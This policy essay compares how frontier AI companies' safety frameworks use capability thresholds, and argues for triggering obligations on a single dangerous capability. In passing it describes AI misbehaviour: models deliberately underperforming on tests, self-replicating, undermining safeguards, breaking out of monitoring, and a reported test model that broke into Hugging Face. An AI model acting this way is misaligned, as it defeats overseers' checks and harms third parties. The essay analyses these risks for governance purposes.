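# Should a single dangerous capability trigger safety obligations in frontier AI policies?

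## What is a capability threshold, and what does crossing one require?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Many companies that build them publish policies for handling severe risks, and most of these policies are based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A company might promise extra protection for any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Policies usually name several such abilities, in areas like biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research (AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers). A policy could impose obligations when a model reaches a dangerous level in one area, or only after it shows a combination of abilities, or based on a judgment about the model as a whole.

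A developer that sets a capability threshold makes an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay release or further development until they are ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a US think tank, gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may release such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot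 do both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing earlier, at the first warning signs.

People could agree on the commitment while disagreeing about the danger, which was part of its appeal. Those who expected dangerous models soon could support it because it would bring safeguards soon, and those who thought the worry overblown could support it because they expected it to require little more than some testing.

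The idea came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what such a policy needs: limits on capability, the protections each limit calls for, tests that catch warning signs early, a readiness to pause, and a way for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its commitments. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one, in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version in May 2024. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covers twelve company policies, nine of which have capability thresholds. California law (Senate Bill 53) now requires large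 frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

### From a skill to a risk

People who argue about thresholds often don't distinguish between a skill, a capability domain, a route to harm and a risk. Coding is a good example of how these differ.

Solving a well-specified programming task is a narrow skill. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model "medium" on its autonomy scale if it could solve such tasks on a small, standalone codebase. A "high" rating required open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase, and the work had to be a significant step towards a model improving itself. Only "critical" required fully autonomous AI research, such as finding and validating a way to double the efficiency of computing power. AI research is a capability domain, a body of work that includes coding, deciding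 which experiments are worth running and judging whether they worked.

A capability domain is distinct from the harm it could lead to, and a route to harm is the chain of events that connects them. For automated AI research, the usual chain is a feedback loop. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that the top research teams probably had a few hundred people each, and that a model able to stand in for them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands. AI could then improve faster than anyone could test it or prepare for it. Risk is how likely the chain is to end in harm and how bad that harm would be. Much of the risk depends on factors outside the model. OpenAI noted, for instance, that limited access to computing power would still hold back a model at the "high" level.

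Cyberattack has the same structure, and Karnofsky proposed two thresholds for it. One covers the full range of cyber operations at the level of a top intelligence service. The other covers only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. He was hesitant about the narrower threshold because software developers can use the same skill to find and patch flaws first, and because an attacker needs much more than a flaw. But a large enough supply of high-value attack methods might overwhelm the people who write the patches. His precedent was the 2017 NotPetya attack, which relied mainly on two exploits and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

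Karnofsky included a capability only if it created a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. So he chose his thresholds by thinking about risk, although each one describes an ability.

### Thresholds on computing power, capability and risk

A rule could set its limit directly on risk instead of on capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three quantities that a rule could limit and proposes a different use for each.

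The crudest threshold is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A US executive order required developers to notify the government above 10<sup>26</sup>, until it was rescinded on 20 January 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to capability, which is itself only a rough guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and never to decide whether a release may go ahead.

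A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself. Other industries use such thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI risk threshold might cap how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. In theory, risk is the right thing to limit, but it is hard to estimate reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to underestimate the risk.

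Capability thresholds track danger more closely than compute thresholds do, and they are easier to test than risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds but derive them from risk. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then map the main routes to harm, then find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. Thresholds set that way can be too strict, and they can be inconsistent because thresholds in different domains may represent different amounts of risk.

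### Testing for a threshold

The definitive test for the weapons threshold would be to give novices a model and basic equipment and tell them to build and release a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so evaluators use substitutes. They can have volunteers do comparably difficult laboratory work on a harmless organism or, far more cheaply, have the model answer questions about biology. The question tests are informative mainly when a model fails them, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser. A model that answers them well may still not be one.

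As models improve, easy tests stop being reassuring. Karnofsky proposed defining in advance what he called limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could realistically run. A model that passed them might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but developers would have no practical way to find out, so he thought they should assume a strong possibility that the model has it. Precautionary activation is the field's term for applying safeguards because developers cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, without proof that it has.

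Results also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with a better one, which an attacker will look for. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) counted whatever a model could do after improvements costing less than 1% of its total training cost. OpenAI planned to test versions of its models that it had tuned for the misuse in question. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared addressed elicitation.

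Tests can also overstate a model's capability, because the model may have memorised similar problems during training and be unable to handle new ones. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a buffer, so that safeguards apply once tests suggest that the threshold is near. This makes a developer less likely to act too late, but more likely to apply safeguards unnecessarily.

### Four kinds of trigger

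If tests give a model a score in each domain, a trigger is a rule that turns those scores into a yes or a no. For example, a hypothetical model might score 90 for cyber, 20 for biology, 20 for AI research and 40 for autonomy (the ability to carry out long tasks without human help), with the limit set at 60.

| Design | Rule | Result for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-capability trigger | One score at or above its limit is enough | Fires, because cyber is 90 |
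| Combined trigger | Two or more conditions must hold together; here, cyber and autonomy must both reach 60 | Does not fire, because autonomy is 40 |
| Aggregate trigger | One overall measure must reach the limit; here, the average score | Does not fire, because the average is 42.5 |
| Holistic assessment | No fixed formula; reviewers weigh capabilities, safeguards, access and behaviour | Depends on the reviewers |

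The average score is far below its threshold. With cyber at 90, the other three scores would have to total 150 to reach it, and they total 80. A limit on training compute is also an aggregate trigger, because it puts a single number on the whole model. Holistic reviewers might clear the invented model if only vetted security teams could use it, or restrict it if it had tried to get around its monitoring. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows some holistic judgment. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, but they may also use risk estimates or the model's propensities.

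When a policy lists many thresholds, crossing any one of them is usually enough to trigger obligations, so the policy has many single-capability triggers rather than one combined trigger. Under Anthropic's first policy, for example, the stricter safety level, ASL-3, applied to any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. OpenAI's commitments likewise took effect when any one category of risk rose, on the grounds that abilities in different domains do not improve at the same rate.

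A policy can also nest one design inside another. Anthropic's test for self-replication was a 50% success rate across a list of tasks, so an aggregate score determined whether a single-capability trigger was met. What counts as a single capability depends on how finely a policy divides abilities, and a domain as broad as cyber already includes many skills.

According to Koessler and colleagues, US rocket launches used to face a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three risks: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for the three together. A launch with risks of 50, 10 and 10 in a million would break the old rule but satisfy the new one, because its total is 70. Adding the numbers makes sense there because all three measure harm to people. Cyber and biology scores have no such common unit, so their average is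 much harder to interpret.

Each of these rules can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when a model triggers an obligation without posing the danger that the threshold stands for. A missed danger occurs when a model poses that danger but triggers no obligation. Telling which error a rule has made requires knowing how the capability could lead to harm, which the scores alone don't show. If a cyber score of 90 means that unskilled criminals can shut down a power grid with the model's help, the combined rule and the average have both missed a danger. If serious damage would require a model that can run the whole attack on its own, and this one cannot, the single trigger has raised a false alarm. In 2023, METR worried that nobody might manage to build tests that reliably catch the early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms. How much of one error to accept in order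 to avoid the other is a separate question, which depends on how likely each error is and how bad its consequences would be.

### What crossing a threshold can require

Crossing a threshold can trigger obligations that vary widely in how much they burden a company. One of the lightest is a duty to report. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could also hold a veto. Further testing, perhaps by outside evaluators, takes more time but doesn't change the product. More demanding obligations include stronger security for the model's weights and safeguards on use, such as refusals and monitoring. The heaviest make the company lose business by requiring it to limit release to trusted customers, delay release, or, at the extreme, halt training. In METR's comparison of twelve policies, all included safeguards on deployment, eleven covered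 the security of weights, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a "high" rating in any category, measured before safeguards, required tighter security, and OpenAI would not deploy the model until safeguards brought the rating down to "medium". A "critical" rating stopped further development, except safety work, until safeguards brought it down to "high". METR's proposal went further for the most extreme abilities. If a model could automate AI research and set off a rapid escalation, METR thought a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause, because adequate protection could depend on scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict.

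A policy can set a threshold without fixing the response in advance. Google DeepMind's first framework named critical levels in four domains and listed possible safeguards, but left the company to match safeguards to levels case by case. Dragan and colleagues wanted the plan for each model to reflect the overall balance of benefits and risks and the setting in which people would use it. One capability was therefore enough to require a plan, but the company would decide what went into it through a holistic assessment.

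## Which company policies act on a single capability today?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a policy under which a single dangerous capability creates an obligation, regardless of the model's abilities in other domains or its average score. But the three companies track different capabilities, so OpenAI's policy could require it to stop training a model that would cross none of Anthropic's thresholds.

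OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI also wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in under five months. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which succeeds the one Google DeepMind announced in 2024, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

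| Policy | Domains | Trigger | Obligation | Stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | Any one domain at "High" or "Critical" | High: tighter security, plus safeguards that vary by domain. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has set adequate standards | High: mainly release, plus large-scale internal use for cyber. Critical: from training onwards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
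| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Any one domain, mostly by risk tier | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable | Release, and internal use in some cases | OpenAI, advised by the same group |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Any one of four thresholds | Company plans for safeguards, security, monitoring and public reports | Internal use and release | Anthropic, weighing risks against benefits, with some outside review |
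| Google, Frontier Safety Framework v3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Any one capability level | Security for the weights, safeguards on use, and a written safety argument at the critical levels | Mainly release, plus high-risk internal use for AI research; weight security also applies during development | Google, through internal governance |

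### How a capability gets onto the list

A single-capability trigger can only catch a danger that someone has put on the list, and OpenAI explains its choices in the most detail. It starts from a definition of severe harm: an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes what OpenAI calls a Tracked Category, with thresholds and regular testing, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

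1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI has tests, or could build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one realistic scenario in the domain would reach the definition above.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
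5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to reverse it.

Three domains currently qualify, and each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it would make an existing kind of attack significantly more likely or more damaging, and "Critical" if it would create a kind of threat with no real precedent. In biology, for instance, a High model could give someone with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model would be Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it could run the whole production process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

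Because a risk must be measurable to be tracked, a very dangerous capability may stay off the list if nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI took nuclear and radiological weapons off its tracked list in 2025, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Leaving such capabilities off the list prevents meaningless test results from triggering safety obligations, but it also means missing some dangers.

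OpenAI compares each new model with a fixed 2021 baseline, not with whatever is already available. Otherwise, a series of small steps could carry the whole industry past a dangerous level without any one model seeming to add much. Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for novel weapons, which uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

OpenAI has five Research Categories for capabilities that worry it but don't meet its criteria for tracking: carrying out long tasks without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. For these, OpenAI promises mainly to do research, such as working out how the harm might happen and developing better tests, and to share summaries where feasible. Some of these capabilities also affect the safeguards for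 a model that is already High or Critical in a tracked domain. For self-replication, OpenAI's listed response is to make it a tracked category, which would still require someone to write the thresholds and safeguards.

Google sets its thresholds by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm. Each threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable for further development and release. This is sensible if the levels cover every severe danger, but a model that poses a danger they omit would pass by default.

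The companies also differ on how severe a harm must be. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's definition sets a lower bar, and the definition in its legal framework sets a much lower one, a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement about domains.

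### Cyber, manipulation and other disputed domains

All three companies have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI research. They agree on little else.

| Domain | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Tiers | Two thresholds | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, but the upper tiers describe only biology and chemistry | None | Included with other weapons |
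| Cyberattack | Threshold | Tiers | None | Threshold |
| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | Listed, without tiers | None | Threshold |
| AI research | Threshold | Part of loss of control | Threshold | Threshold |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Research only | Tiers, mostly provisional | Threshold that also depends on how people use the system | Lower, less demanding level |

The most consequential gap is in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in any domain, and that finding alone required safeguards during development as well as before release. The same finding about an Anthropic model would not, by itself, cross any of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July policy.

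Hacking skill could help a model cross one of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for misaligned AI. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. A model in that position would be more worrying if it were skilled at hacking. Anthropic can also choose to hold back any model, and in April 2026 it clarified that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it to. Whether holding back is required or optional may make no difference to a company that already intends to be careful, but a threshold is meant to bind the company when it would rather release.

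Anthropic may have left out cyber because its bar for harm is higher. A wave of cyberattacks that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but might not destabilise global systems. Karnofsky hesitates over a narrow cyber threshold because defenders can use the same skill to fix flaws, which may be another reason for caution. Neither reason seems strong enough to leave cyber out altogether, since Anthropic could set a cyber threshold high enough to meet its own definition.

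The companies also disagree about manipulation. Google has a Critical Capability Level for models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 framework but dropped it in 2025. It argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on banning the use of its products for political manipulation and on investigating misuse.

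The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but pointed out that OpenAI's own earlier Critical threshold had described a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. Such a model would be dangerous under any reasonable definition, and it is hard to see how society could respond in time. For weaker models OpenAI has the better argument, because the damage from an influence campaign depends heavily on who runs it and how many people it reaches, and testing the model before release would reveal little about either.

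Manipulation then returned through the EU's Code of Practice, which covers it. OpenAI's legal framework covers it too, so the company now has two policies with different lists. The legal framework has the longer list, but it sets no capability tiers for manipulation and therefore has no threshold that could trigger an obligation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

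### Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI

The policies that four other large developers published in 2025 mostly had the same basic structure. Amazon set critical thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, and promised not to deploy a model that exceeded any of them without appropriate safeguards. Microsoft tracked capabilities related to weapons, cyber operations and advanced autonomy, first using general benchmarks to identify the models that needed a closer look in each domain.

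Meta's framework covered only cyber risks and chemical and biological weapons. Its thresholds were closer to risk thresholds than to capability thresholds, because Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a specific catastrophic scenario. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. If the model helped significantly but did not enable the whole scenario, Meta would not release it. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its own five criteria.

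xAI's approach in 2025 was the least like the others. Some of its main limits applied to how a model behaved with its safeguards on. For instance, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about weapons. A limit like this measures whether the safeguards work on the questions that xAI chose to ask. It gives no warning that a model has become more dangerous underneath, which matters if somebody later finds a way around the safeguards or steals the weights.

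### What a crossing obliges each company to do

Safeguards mostly match the domain. Under OpenAI's framework, every High rating requires tighter security for the model. A High rating in biology also requires safeguards against malicious users before release. A High rating in cybersecurity requires those same safeguards. It also requires, for large-scale use inside OpenAI, safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. A model that can hack might be able to break out of the systems that contain and monitor it. A High rating in AI self-improvement requires only the tighter security, because OpenAI treats that level mainly as a warning that it must prepare for the next one.

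At the Critical level, OpenAI's obligations are the same in every domain. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough, and the safeguards must apply during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model. This is the heaviest obligation that a single capability creates in any of the three main policies.

Google is more lenient during development. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse, such as cyber, Google must reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level before releasing it to the public, but not before using it internally or training it further. For AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, since a model that automates research could do harm without leaving the company. Google must secure the model's weights in all these cases. It also prepares a safety case, a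 structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use.

Google and OpenAI therefore treat the same cyber skill differently before release. Google's approach fits if the main danger is an outsider who misuses the model. But safeguards that start at release come too late if the model might attack other systems during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in 2026. A separate part of Google's framework covers misalignment, but there too the safeguards on use apply to external release and high-risk internal use, not to further development.

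Anthropic's obligations are harder to classify. For each threshold, it lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, it plans to keep or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers (automated filters) that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security for the model weights. For novel weapons, it would cover more kinds of use with protections at least as strong. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them.

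The gap between the columns is widest for automated research. Anthropic recommends that every developer in the industry should be able to argue strongly that nobody, including a malicious insider or a team backed by a major state, would become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all its critical AI development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and published risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

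A single capability still has consequences under Anthropic's policy, but the company no longer promises that if a model crosses a threshold, it will hold the model back until the risk is low. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now says it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry-wide standard.

### The rewrite that OpenAI promised

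OpenAI's framework may be the next to change. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting it because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI described the change more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promising to "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment work and security together across training and deployment.

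OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so version 2 is still its published policy. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, grouped safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. If the new version is organized the same way, a model's stage of development may matter as much as which threshold it has crossed.

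The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025, when it had no Critical models, that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Version 2 requires the company to halt until it has specified standards for a Critical model, but doesn't contain those standards. Astra then reached Critical with version 2 still in place, and OpenAI's announcement linked to the April 2025 update when it named the framework. The announcement and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the release, explained the safeguards OpenAI had chosen. The trigger worked in that one capability led to extra safeguards. But OpenAI decided which safeguards would be enough when it already had the model and wanted to release it, which is the situation that if-then commitments should prevent.

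### How much discretion remains

None of these policies imposes an obligation just because a test score passes a line. At OpenAI, people exercise judgment at every step. The company uses what it calls a holistic risk assessment to choose which domains to track. It then runs automated tests on each model, having set in advance the scores that suggest a threshold may be near. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the results alongside all its other information, including how reliable the tests are. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

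The same group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject with oversight from a board committee. Crossing a capability threshold therefore obliges OpenAI to have adequate safeguards, but its leadership makes the final decision on what is adequate.

Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk and to balance safety with innovation. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. It gives outsiders slightly more of a role than Google does. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Such a review can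 embarrass the company but can't block its decisions.

Some discretion is unavoidable because a test score is weak evidence about real-world danger, but the policies may be too vague about how sure the company must be. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but still badly inadequate, especially on misalignment. It objected that OpenAI generally gave no level of assurance for its safeguards, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism seems right about the safeguards but is less fair to the thresholds, which are specific enough that outsiders can argue about whether a model has met them.

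OpenAI may also relax its requirements in a domain if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that domain without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

Google allows itself more latitude. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. It can also accept security that only matches what other developers apply to similar models. If two companies reasoned this way about each other, both could end up with weak protection, even though each had correctly found that its model had crossed a threshold.

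Anthropic responded to competition by moving its most demanding standards into the recommendations for the industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to plan for. Some of its commitments also apply only if it can be confident that relevant competitors meet the same standard.

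## Why might one capability be enough?

The three main policies list different capabilities, but under each of them a single listed capability can create an obligation. Four arguments support that design. A model causes harm by a particular route, so its weaknesses in other areas may not prevent that harm. Safeguards against one kind of harm often do nothing about another. A company can state a narrow threshold in advance, and outsiders can check it. A fixed rule is also harder to bend when a company is about to release a product. These arguments vary in strength, and they apply much better to biological weapons than to persuasion.

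### Harm follows a route

A dangerous skill does not become safer just because the model is bad at something else. A chemist's ability to make a nerve agent doesn't depend on whether they can write software. The hypothetical model with a cyber score of 90 and an average of 42.5 could be as useful to a hacker as a model that scored 90 in everything. A weakness protects people only if it prevents the model from being used to cause harm, and you can't tell that from an average score.

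Biological weapons are the clearest case of one capability being enough. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a hypothetical attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. This person has the intent and can do the physical work, but lacks know-how, including the judgment to work out what went wrong when a step fails. Society relies heavily on the fact that only a small share of the population has that expertise and few of those people would want to use it to kill.

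A model would have to give the help an expert adviser would give. OpenAI tests for this across five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), with questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Its legal framework separates two levels of help. At the lower level, a model might collect public information, find relevant papers and even give step-by-step guidance. At the higher level, talking to the model is like talking to a specialist. It gives details a non-specialist would struggle to find, and its troubleshooting works.

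The model's other skills hardly matter, because the attacker asks the questions, buys the equipment, does the laboratory work and decides to carry on after a failure. The model doesn't have to hack, do AI research or work alone for days. It needs some general abilities, such as following a long conversation and interpreting a photograph of an experiment, but a test of whether novices succeed with the model's help already covers those.

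Some invented numbers show how much the spread of expertise could matter. Suppose 10,000 people have the expertise for an attack, and one person in 10 million would attempt one. The expected number of expert attackers is 0.001. Now suppose a model offers the same expertise to 100 million people and gives each a 10% chance of success, which is roughly what the Carnegie Endowment means by a "substantial" chance. On average, ten people would try and one would succeed, regardless of how well the model codes.

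One objection is that a capability is not a risk, because attackers face other obstacles. Strict controls on DNA synthesis, for example, might stop even an attacker with good advice. If such controls stopped 99% of attempts, the expected number of successes would fall from one to 0.01. So the same model could be far more dangerous where controls are weak than where they are strong.

This objection is mostly a reason to define the threshold carefully. The Carnegie threshold already allows for obstacles, because a model crosses it only if it would give a novice a substantial chance of producing *and releasing* a catastrophic weapon. If controls made that nearly impossible, no model would cross the threshold. The objection does hold for nuclear weapons, where an attacker also needs fissile material and specialised equipment that advice cannot provide. It also applies to question-and-answer tests,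 which leave out most of the practical obstacles and can therefore raise false alarms.

Another objection, strongest in cybersecurity, is that the same skill helps defenders. Karnofsky thought that a model with strong hacking skills might help defenders at least as much as attackers, but that nobody could count on this, especially in the short run. He suggested intensively assessing the model's value to both sides before releasing it widely. A single-capability trigger is compatible with that because an obligation need not be a ban. A company could give defenders access first, and OpenAI lists restricting access to trusted users among its possible safeguards. The objection is weaker in biology, because defenders can distribute a software patch within hours of writing it, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, manufacture and deliver.

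### Matching safeguards to dangers

A company can't choose safeguards knowing only that a model is dangerous overall. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop a model from breaking out of the system that contains it. OpenAI therefore starts with the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how well each safeguard must work. It might use refusals, monitoring and access checks against malicious users, and if the threat is a model acting on its own, it might restrict the model's permissions or have people and other AI systems oversee its actions.

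Narrow triggers also limit the side effects of safeguards. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment said that developers did not yet know how to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without making them refuse nearly everything. A company that knows the danger is in biology can let its model wrongly refuse some biology questions without making it worse at accounting.

This argument is weaker for the security of model weights. Anyone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, so a company doesn't need to know which capability is dangerous before it secures the weights. OpenAI requires the same tighter security for a High rating in any of its three domains. The Carnegie Endowment noted that many threats call for similar protections, and that weight security would probably help against dangers nobody has thought of yet.

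Matching safeguards too narrowly can also leave gaps. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's framework acknowledges misalignment risks in several domains, yet requires safeguards against a misaligned model only when the High rating is in cybersecurity. AI Lab Watch noticed the same limit. If a model rated High in any tracked domain can also carry out long tasks on its own, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response, but OpenAI has not set a threshold for that ability.

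### Thresholds that outsiders can check

If a company promises to keep "overall risk" acceptable, outsiders who think the risk is too high have little specific evidence to cite. They can more easily investigate whether a model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. They can ask for the company's test results, challenge the experts who interpreted them, or run their own tests.

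Stating the threshold early also helps the company itself, because evaluators know what their tests should detect and managers can plan. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to increase hiring sharply to have a reasonable chance of meeting its ASL-3 standard in time. A company that waited for a general sense of alarm would probably start hiring too late.

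But a model can pass or fail a narrow test for reasons unrelated to its ability. It might appear incapable because it refuses to answer a biology question it could answer, or because it deliberately underperforms. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse requests on safety grounds. If it finds that a model is underperforming deliberately, it suggests either overcoming this or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

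High scores can mislead too, as OpenAI acknowledges. The remedy for both kinds of error is more and better tests of the *same* capability. Requiring a second capability would not fix a bad biology test, and it would add another test that could be wrong.

A more serious problem is that thresholds have been unclear in practice. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a 2026 news summary, Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some thresholds are also hard to check from outside. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Outsiders can understand that standard, but most of the evidence is available only to OpenAI. A narrow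 threshold is easier to check only if the company also defines it by something others can observe.

### Commercial pressure at release

By the time a model is ready for release, the company has already paid to train it, and its competitors may be about to release their own. People who want the release to go ahead will tend to read uncertain evidence in its favour. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting risk limits in advance can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable and make a company more likely to act on its risk estimates. The same reasoning applies to capability thresholds. A single trigger is also harder to avoid than a combined one. If the rule requires both hacking skill and autonomy, a company can avoid the obligation by raising doubt about either.

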